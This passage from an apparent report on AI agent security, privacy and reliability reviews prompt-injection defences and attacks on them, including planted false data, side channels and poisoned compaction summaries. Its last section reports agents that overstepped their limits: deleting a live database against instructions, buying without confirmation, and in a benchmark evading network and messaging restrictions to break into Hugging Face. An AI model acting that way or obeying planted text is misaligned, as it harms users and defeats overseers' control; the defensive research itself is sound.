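A monitor can work as designed and still miss some failures because it doesn't check for them. The simplest example is false content. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's accounts, and the supplier has planted a line telling AI readers to describe its debts as minor. The agent follows its plan by reading the file and writing the summary, but the summary understates the debts and the user signs a bad contract. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's inventors explicitly exclude this kind of harm from its scope.

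False content can also change the details of an allowed action. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price online, where an attacker has planted a higher one. CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's payment tool checks the source of the recipient's name but not of the amount, so it would allow the payment. The same fixed policy can also be too strict. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy would block the payment because the recipient's details aren't in the request.

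Side channels leak information through an agent's behaviour rather than its messages. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two in its own system, one of which uses errors. For example, a planted line could make the program crash if the mailbox mentions a merger, just before the program would open a page on the attacker's site. If the visit never comes, the attacker learns that there is probably a merger. Each leak is small, but an attacker may be able to repeat it. Closing these channels makes a monitor more complicated and so harder to verify.

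Labels can be wrong from the start. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. If a company connects its customer database to an agent and forgets to label the comments field, any customer could write text that the system treats as trusted. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block legitimate actions until somebody labelled the data.

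An attacker's text can also end up in policies that a model writes. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that the rule updates Progent makes during a task added permission to pay an attacker's account in 8 sessions out of a set of 80. They applied the updates without asking anyone, as Progent's own scripts do. A user who read each request carefully might have refused the added permission.

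Sometimes the right policy isn't clear even to a careful person. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. A harder example comes from Xiang and colleagues. A developer asks a coding agent to investigate a bug report and propose a fix, and the report includes a command that downloads and runs a program to reproduce the bug. Running the command is relevant to the request but may give whoever wrote the report control of the machine, and human developers make this mistake too.

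### When a summary speaks for the user

Long conversations are also a problem for defences that take their rules from the user's request. Progent normally writes its rules once per session, but people ask for more than one thing. In tests by Fei and colleagues, an agent with rules frozen at the first request completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent wrote new rules for each request. Any practical version would probably need to rewrite its rules this way, and then it matters a great deal which text counts as the user's request.

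This becomes a problem at compaction, when the harness condenses a long conversation into a summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user. This is how an attacker could exploit it:

1. The user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, and it gives a different account number as a plain fact, with no instruction.
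2. The harness compacts the conversation. The summary includes both numbers.
3. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.
4. Progent reads the summary as the user's own words and writes a rule that allows a payment to the attacker's account.

In this set-up, the rules allowed the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. When a stronger model wrote the rules, they allowed it in 59% of cases. When Progent saw only what the user had written, it never allowed that account. Fei and colleagues then let an agent act under the rules written from the summary, and it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 trials. The researchers had themselves combined Progent with the summaries, so these figures don't measure how often Claude Code or Codex would make such a payment.

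A better summariser helps with only part of this. Strong models flagged injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or address, but they rarely flagged false data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any monitor that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. Then:

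p_L − p_A ≤ TV

TV is again the total variation distance, here between what the monitor reads in the two cases. If the attacker copies the format of real rent notices perfectly, TV is 0, and the monitor must accept forged notices exactly as often as real ones.

Under the proposed fix, the agent still reads the summary, but the monitor receives only the user's own messages, word for word, with a cryptographic tag that shows where they came from. In 40 attacked sessions with this fix, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. The agent completed at most 19 tasks in those sessions, compared with 27 when it could read the full conversation. The fix also can't help when the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay whatever account the notice gives", unless something else confirms who wrote the document.

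Stored memory extends the same risk to later sessions. If a hijacked agent can write an attacker's instructions into a project instruction file, and the harness loads that file as a user message in the next session, those instructions will have the user's authority.

### Attackers who adapt

The main tests of these designs used a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show what an attacker who knows the design could do. Clever wording might mislead the model that writes the rules, even though it can't change a fixed rule.

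Narisetty and colleagues tried this against Progent in June 2026. Their injections described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. Both the agent and the rule writer ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of the standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time on average.

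Narisetty and colleagues rightly call this a single data point. They tested one defence on one weak model with one hand-written attack. The attack's polite wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure could be due to a poor attack. In one of the three simulated workplaces, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the other two. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and their results haven't been peer reviewed.

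In this test, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model might write better rules, but each call would also cost more.

In AutoDojo, a broader test, a strong language model writes an injection, is told only whether it worked, and revises it, for six rounds. Against GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate for the filter PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. System-level defences did much better. DRIFT's rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, perhaps because it relies on a model's judgement while the agent is running. Progent's rate was 7.7%, and Progent was the only one of five strong-looking defences that the adaptive attacks didn't weaken. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Progent reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by at most 7 points here, far less than on AgentDyn,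 so the loss evidently depends a lot on the tasks and the model.

Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the user left unspecified. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content decide what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For more specific requests, the rate was 63.9% or lower. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate to 11% or less for every kind of request. They did this partly by allowing the agent only to read on many open-ended requests, which is safe but doesn't get the user's to-do list done.

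These results are the best evidence so far that system-level defences hold up better than filters. But AutoDojo's attacks are still weaker than those that broke the twelve earlier defences, because its attacker isn't told which defence it faces and has only six rounds. Narisetty and colleagues also left out attacks that use only permitted actions, which an attacker facing a working monitor would probably try first.

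### Leaving it to the user

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is simpler. As SC Media summarises it, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments without sending data to anyone.

An ordinary mail assistant does all three. Its developer could require the user's approval before it sends anything, but would then depend on the user to spot a bad reply. Red Hat adds that the rule works only if developers classify every tool and data source correctly, and that an attacker can later gain influence over a source they once trusted.

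Most of the designs above also ask the user to decide when their rules can't settle a question. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can try to deceive the user as well as the model, and that people who see too many requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. They suggest that future tests count how often a defence asks for approval.

The existing tests provide little evidence of how real users would behave. Shi and colleagues mostly approved Progent's requests automatically, and the AgentDyn agents were instructed not to ask. Whoever reviewed Progent's rules by hand presumably knew that attacks were coming, unlike an office worker approving the tenth request of the day. Until somebody measures how often such workers approve malicious requests, human approval shouldn't count as a guarantee.

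The number of requests is easier to control than the quality of the user's answers, although tasks longer than AgentDojo's would probably produce more requests. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking clarifying questions at the start, when the user is still paying attention, and learning from earlier answers. Neither idea would help much with CaMeL's hardest case, where the user has to tell whether an unfamiliar address belongs to Marta.

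### What products use

A sponsored article in SC Media from August 2026 says that no mainstream harness has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, and names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. The writer works at Sophos, a security company, and recommends other protections that companies can install now, so the claim needs some support from elsewhere. Codex isn't on the list, but Bolin's account of it is consistent with the claim, because the model reads tool results before it chooses the next call. For the listed products, the claim is plausible but rests mainly on the article.

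Coding agents do come with simpler limits. Claude Code has a sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and OpenClaw can run its tools in isolated containers. Users have to switch both on. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. An agent that has been given a password and can reach the internet can still leak the password.

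Some products also check individual actions, but use a model's judgement instead of fixed rules. Examples are Anthropic's Auto Mode and Guardian, a reviewer in Codex that compares risky tool calls with what the user authorised. In tests by Fei and colleagues, Guardian approved two of 33 malicious payments in sessions where the user had told the agent to act on a landlord's notice, and none of 18 in other sessions. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian so that it no longer treats a compaction summary as the user's words. An earlier version had approved 5 of 33 payments after the researchers rewrote the summary to request them, and a later version approved none.

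Companies could add stricter rules without rebuilding their agents. Progent can run as a separate layer in front of an existing agent's tools, and Narisetty and colleagues consider that part of the problem solved, at least in prototypes. Writing rules that let the agent finish a long, unpredictable job is harder, and the AgentDyn results suggest that nobody has managed it yet for general-purpose agents. A company that needs an agent only to pay invoices from known suppliers has a much easier task, because it can list the permitted actions in advance.

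## Can an agent be useful without exposing its user's private life?

An agent that only pays invoices can work with a folder of bills and a payment tool. A personal assistant needs far more information, most of it private. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, centres her criticism of agents on this need for private data. At the SXSW festival in March 2025, she described an agent that books a concert for a group of friends. As Jennings-Trace reports in *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, the agent would need the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. Whittaker thought it would almost certainly send the messages to a cloud server for processing.

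She and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs, made the case at greater length in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* has a transcript. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent needs data to act well. Users can sometimes limit its access, but it then does less for them. Microsoft's own marketing presents access to emails, chats and files as a way to improve Copilot's "contextual awareness".
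2. Operating systems normally keep apps apart, so Signal can't read the user's calendar. An agent that belongs to the operating system crosses those boundaries and collects in one place what many apps held separately. A thief then needs only one break-in.
3. End-to-end encryption protects a message between the sender's device and the recipient's. The recipient's device has to decrypt the message to display it, and an agent that reads the screen gets the text there.

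The encryption still keeps anyone who intercepts the message from reading it, but the user can no longer be sure that only the people in the conversation can. When Microsoft's AI chief predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats, Whittaker told Bloomberg that such access to Signal would be "a kind of a backdoor", according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*.

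She sometimes describes the access as "root", the deepest level of permission on a computer. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2025, she said she was using the word loosely and that not all agents have root access. How much an agent can see varies a great deal between products, which gives her critics grounds to disagree.

### The idea or the rush?

In Geneva, the journalist Kenneth Cukier asked Whittaker whether she objected to agents themselves or to how companies build them. "Yes, it's an implementation concern," she said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). She blamed companies that were rushing to find a profitable use for expensive models, and asked for slower, stricter security engineering.

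By December she sounded more pessimistic. She and Tiwari called the privacy and security problems fundamental, and said it wasn't clear how anyone could respect privacy while building agents "in the way they're being created today". They are objecting to general-purpose assistants with standing access to everything. They accept that an agent confined to email would be safer, but don't think companies are selling that.

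Cukier suggested that Signal could stay off limits to agents. Signal wants this too, but it needs the operating system's help. Anthropic's head of product public policy, Ashley Zlatinov, favours several layers of protection, including lists of approved websites, monitoring and tests by outside experts. She told a webinar covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that users might also choose which kinds of access always need their approval.

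These layers mainly keep outsiders from misusing an agent, and do much less to limit what the agent tells the people it is supposed to talk to.

### What the receptionist needs to know

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a clinic appointment about her panic attacks and tell her employer she'll be away. The receptionist needs her name, date of birth and probably the reason for the visit. Her employer needs to know that she'll be out on Thursday morning. If the agent also tells the employer about the panic attacks, it has harmed her. The receptionist doesn't need to know that she wants an early slot because she is on probation at work.

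Neither fact is simply secret or public. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, whether information can be passed on appropriately depends on the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data that a patient would share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

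A perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't help this user, because nobody planted malicious instructions. The agent revealed too much while doing the job she gave it. Confidentiality labels would help if somebody had recorded who may read each fact, but a calendar or a to-do list mixes items meant for different people, and most users will never label them.

### How often agents say too much

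Researchers first tested whether models protect private information mostly without using a working agent. PrivacyLens, from 2024, asks models questions about privacy and has them take a single action in a written scenario, while CIMemories tests what a chatbot reveals from its stored memories. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) had agents complete whole tasks on simulated websites and checked whether they used sensitive information that the task didn't require. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all sometimes did.

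Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each of their 117 scenarios specifies facts that the agent's message must include and others that it must leave out. They started from 28 ordinary requests and used an automated search to find variations on which a separate set of trial agents finished the task but also leaked.

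On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios and included everything they should in 68.8%. An agent that refuses to act can't leak, so Goel and Gurevych also calculated leakage among the scenarios that the agent attempted:

L_eng = L / (1 − R)

L is the share of all scenarios with a leak, and R is the share the agent refused. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so its leak rate among the scenarios it didn't refuse, L/(1 − R), was 32.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused almost nothing, and its rate was 14.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including the required facts but the worst at leaving out the rest, with a rate of 98.3%.

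In another test, the agents had to click through the apps themselves. One user asked Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send the remaining items to Nora, who wanted a status update. The agent sent all twelve, including entries about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a serious leak, but the user asked for the remaining items, and many people wouldn't mind Nora knowing about the vet. Any measurement of this kind depends on someone's view of what is appropriate to share.

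Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tried to make that judgement more reliable. They had a language model assess each fact from three points of view, ranging from strict to relaxed about privacy, and protected a fact only if all three agreed. The model then checked the result against the text of a privacy law or policy. They also made sure an agent could finish every task without revealing a protected fact. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra sends the hiring manager details from a background check.

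The benchmark has 936 tasks in 11 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. These are some of the results:

| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
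| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The harness changes the result by 8 to 11 points for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the model isn't solely responsible. The last column also shows that Opus 5 in Claude Code evidently leaks repeatedly on some tasks and handles others well. If every task carried the same independent risk, an agent that leaked 32.5% of the time would leak at least once in five runs on about 86% of tasks, but Opus 5 did so on 46%. This pattern should make the bad cases easier for a developer to find.

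Agents were much better at protecting data that is widely known to be sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Models seem to have learned which kinds of data are usually secret, which is easier than judging who should receive a particular piece of information.

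These percentages don't estimate how often an assistant leaks in daily use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and they reworded the requests to invite disclosure, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing. Goel and Gurevych say that their rates should be used to rank agents. The rankings are still informative, and in both benchmarks an agent's ability to finish a task is a poor predictor of how well it protects private information.

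### Telling the agent to be discreet

The easiest remedy is to give the agent instructions about privacy. Goel and Gurevych tried three instructions on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One told the agent to name the recipient, and what that recipient should see, before writing anything. With this instruction, average leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages with all the required facts rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The other two instructions reduced leakage by about as much.

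A separate model that censored finished messages also reduced leakage, but it was far less useful. It had no information about the task and deleted so many necessary facts that only 22.5% of messages remained complete. The agent seems better placed to decide what to share than a filter that has only the finished message.

Kamalika Chaudhuri, who worked on AgentDAM, says by contrast in *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (2025) that instructions of this kind "did not help very much", although the AgentDAM paper reports that one of them reduced leakage. The results may differ because newer models follow such instructions better, or because the tasks were different. Even on the better figures, the agent reveals too much in about one in six of these deliberately hard cases.

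### Giving the agent less to tell

Data minimisation means using only the information a task requires. In Chaudhuri's example, an agent should use her social security number to file her taxes but not her travel expenses. A design called AirGapAgent enforces this with a second model, which filters the user's data before the agent sees it. Because the agent can't disclose data it never received, this protects the user from careless disclosure and from anyone who later hijacks the agent, provided the filter correctly predicts what the task needs.

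Protecting private data requires limiting what an agent can open, but many systems only tell the agent what it may use. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web agents that lacked information they needed. The agents searched for it in more sensitive sources that they could reach but weren't authorized to use, and misleading guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had gathered. Instructions to respect least privilege only partly reduced these disclosures, and the agents finished fewer tasks.

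A firmer version of the same idea is to set permissions for each task. To schedule the clinic visit, an agent needs only the times when the user is free, and many calendars can share those without the titles of her appointments. A fresh session given only the words "away Thursday morning" could write the message to her employer. She would still get her appointment, and no mistake in that session could reveal why she was away.

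Somebody has to set those limits, though. Whittaker says a trip from Paris to Berlin could easily involve hundreds of requests to other services, and a system that stops for permission each time does not really act as an agent. Zlatinov worries about "consent fatigue" if an agent asks for approval every 15 or 20 seconds. Developers could avoid most of these permission requests for common jobs by setting the limits in advance. But for an open-ended task, such as organising a birthday party, nobody knows at the start which data the agent will need.

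Limits on memory address leaks that happen long after the user shares something. If an agent remembers its user's panic attacks from March, it may mention them in a work email in June. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* explains that the Model Context Protocol lets memory and context move from one app to another. A developer could delete the agent's notes after each task, or keep separate memories for work and home. These limits help keep facts from one part of the user's life out of another, and they leave less for a thief to steal. But people want an assistant to remember their preferences, which agents leaked more than any other kind of fact in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

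### Keeping the data from the company

The risks described so far come from people who receive the agent's messages or break into it. Whittaker is at least as worried about the company that runs the model and about governments that could demand the company's records.

If the model runs on the user's phone or laptop, the company does not need to receive the data. Whittaker objects that the most capable models are too large for this and that agents usually combine several models, so some of the data still goes to a server. A small local model might be able to sort mail or find a free hour in a calendar. For harder work, the user currently has to choose between a weaker local agent and a stronger one that sends data to a company's servers.

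Confidential computing is meant to avoid that choice. The server's processor keeps the user's data encrypted in memory and isolated from the rest of the machine during processing, so the people who operate the server shouldn't be able to read it. The user's device can also check which software the server is running before sending anything. The user still has to trust the makers of the hardware and software, but not every administrator with access to the machine.

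Neither arrangement affects what the agent does with the data. Whittaker points out that an agent with access to such an isolated area, called a secure enclave, can still leak what it reads there. An agent on the user's phone can tell her employer about the clinic as easily as one in a data centre. Running the agent on her phone also leaves her data on a device that malware might infect, which was the main complaint about Microsoft's Recall.

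### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in 2024 as a search tool for certain Windows computers. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, and a model on the computer reads the text in the image and stores it in a database. The user can later ask for the name of the Korean restaurant Alice mentioned and see the screenshot where she mentioned it. Recall builds the kind of record that would be very useful to a general assistant, though it isn't an agent itself because it doesn't act for the user.

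Tiwari found that one table in the database lists the windows the user opened, another contains the text from the screenshots, and another records how long the user spent in each app. The text includes Signal messages, because Signal has already decrypted them for display. He also found an empty table that seemed intended for sorting activity into topics such as medical, financial and travel.

After security researchers protested, Microsoft delayed the launch until 2025 and changed the design. Users now have to turn Recall on and prove who they are with Windows Hello (which can recognise a face or fingerprint), and an isolated part of the system guards the database. Tiwari grants that these changes make the data almost impossible to extract from an encrypted computer that is switched off, but says infostealers can still get it easily once the user has logged in. He cites a demonstration tool,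 TotalRecall, as proof, but the talk doesn't establish how well it works against the new design.

*AI Agent, AI Spy*, the published summary of Tiwari and Whittaker's talk, credits public outrage for the redesign. The redesign helped people who don't want Recall, since they can now leave it off, and anyone whose laptop is stolen. But it doesn't help Alice, because if her friend turns Recall on, it can save her messages without her permission.

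### Letting apps refuse

Signal therefore decided to block Recall on its own. The only method it found in Microsoft's documentation for developers was the copy protection that stops people from recording Netflix shows. Signal for Windows 11 now turns this protection on by default, which hides its window from Recall. The protection also prevents people from sharing the window in a video call and interferes with the screen readers that blind users rely on. A Windows update could undo it.

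Whittaker and Tiwari want operating systems to offer a proper way to refuse. In their talk, they made three demands:

- Companies should stop deploying agents recklessly in operating systems.
- Agents should stay out of every app unless its developer has explicitly let them in.
- Companies should document what their agents can access, and users should have a live log in plain language, with entries such as "agent read budget.xls".

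The published summary also recommends user controls for each app and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. Its version of the opt-out is narrower because it covers only apps that their developers mark as sensitive.

That narrower version seems better. An opt-out protects everyone in a conversation, including people who never agreed to an agent, and it is the only remedy here that does so without relying on the agent's judgement. But giving every developer a veto would also let companies shut out agents for commercial reasons. Whittaker herself gave the example of Spotify, which wouldn't want a rival's agent to collect its listening data. A user who wants help with her playlists might reasonably think the choice should be hers.

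A complete log of everything an agent has read also has a drawback, because it is another detailed record of the user's life. Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap who spoke at the same webinar as Zlatinov, said that companies also have to consider whether a court could order them to hand over such logs.

### Consent, purpose and responsibility

European data-protection law covers much of this, but its rules rely on somebody deciding in advance what will happen to the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be specific and informed. A user who says "book my trip" has agreed to a result but can't know which of her records the agent will open. The IAPP warns that constant consent prompts may not satisfy regulators either if users stop reading them.

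The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation comes close to contextual integrity. An organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. An employer may have good reason to run a background check on an applicant, but that doesn't entitle its agent to paste the findings into any message about her. Guo and colleagues found that agents broke the GDPR's broad rules on lawful processing, instructions and security more often than its special rules for data such as health records. Language models made those assessments, so they aren't legal findings.

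Responsibility is harder to assign. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. IAPP points out that agents make this distinction less clear because they make decisions with little human input. In the recruiter's case, the employer would normally be the controller, and the company that supplies the agent might be a processor. A processor may act only on the controller's instructions, and nobody instructed the agent to send the background check. But the employer can't easily blame the software, since the employer chose to give the agent access to the file.

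The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it usually doesn't apply to someone using a personal assistant. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the data for her. If her agent sends a family group chat to that company's servers, the company may have legal duties to every relative in the chat, including those who don't know about the agent.

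## Can agents be made reliable when nobody is attacking them?

A mail assistant that leaks no private data and ignores every planted instruction can still misread a date and decline the wrong meeting. The user may notice a mistake like this in a short task, but in a task with hundreds of tool calls, an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of completing a task of n steps is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. To complete 100-step tasks 99% of the time, it could make an error on only about one step in 10,000.

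Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice mistakes and fix them. A coding agent that breaks a program may see a test fail and try again. If e is the chance of an error at each step, and r is the share of errors that the agent or some outside check repairs, the chance of success becomes:

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, repairing half of those errors raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same rate the agent would reach if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

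An agent's error can be corrected only if somebody can detect it and it is reversible. Misreading a date, for example, doesn't produce an error message. An agent also can't unsend an email, so any check on outgoing mail has to happen before the agent sends it.

Errors aren't independent either. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran an agent based on GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

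Much of the agent's failure therefore depended on the task. Retrying wouldn't help with the tasks it always failed, but a company could identify those tasks by testing the agent first and give them to a person.

### Succeeding half the time

METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, runs an agent on them, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the expert's time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the expert time at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the expert time at which that rate is 80%. These horizons measure how hard a task the agent can manage. They don't measure how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

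In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five for Mythos Preview and nearly eleven for Opus 4.5. Few people would accept even an 80% success rate from an agent paying their bills unsupervised.

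These figures are rough. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR also reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same simple curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. An improvement on very hard tasks can tilt that curve and lower the 80% figure, even if the agent has become no worse at easier tasks.

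METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To do so, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That may be right, but it extrapolates to the success rates that matter most for unsupervised work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or above.

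### Four parts of reliability

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One might always fail at the same kind of refund request, while the other fails at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to measure these differences. The group, which is based at Princeton and includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, divides reliability into four parts:

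- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for a task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's confidence is informative. A calibrated agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. An agent with good discrimination is more confident about its successes than about its failures.
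- **Safety**, in their narrow sense, combines how often the agent breaks a rule, such as by refunding more than a customer paid, with how much harm results.

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the group used only the other 26. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded requests, altered data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time.

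Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but consistency and discrimination hardly improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

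Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the scores for each agent across both benchmarks. All the scores below except accuracy run from 0 to 1, with higher being better:

| Measure | Range across 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% to 80% | 80% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when requests are reworded | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.90 |
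| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 | 0.99 |

The most accurate agent coped perfectly with failing tools and almost never broke a rule, but its confidence was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a problem for the common proposal that agents should ask a person when they are unsure. On τ-bench, handing a person the cases in which a model was least confident would usually have worked about as well as handing over cases at random. It would have worked modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

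A high consistency score isn't enough reason to trust an agent, either, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The least accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the others.

Whether the overall improvement is "small" depends on how one measures it. The group's combined score, which leaves out safety, ranges from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable, so the worst agent falls 2.4 times as far short of a perfect score as the best. In accuracy, the worst agent's shortfall is about four times the best agent's. Reliability still seems to lag behind accuracy, but the lag looks smaller by this measure than on a chart of the raw scores.

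In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before. They also think that unpredictable failures will matter in unsupervised, high-stakes work until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, and that agents based on language models aren't on track to get there.

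Two benchmarks can't settle this question. The Princeton group used one harness for each, and another harness might give different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that comparisons between agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge who scores them. The Princeton results are better evidence that accuracy and reliability are distinct than of how far they have diverged.

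For many uses, the gap matters less because a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why programmers adopted coding assistants despite their faults. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant to someone who reads its output, but a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

The size of the worst failure also matters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Severity is hard to judge from the final result alone, since an agent can reach a correct answer by doing something nobody allowed. In a mild case on the GAIA benchmark, many agents went straight to websites that host the answers, and the researchers had to block those sites.

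### Agents that exceed their authority

Some agents have done much worse without an attacker prompting them. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

The most serious case, in July 2026, also began with agents trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off most of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents had no permission to use the internet or, in most cases, to communicate with one another. They got around both restrictions and used an improvised message board to share what they found. They then looked for solutions by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained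 some private data and credentials.

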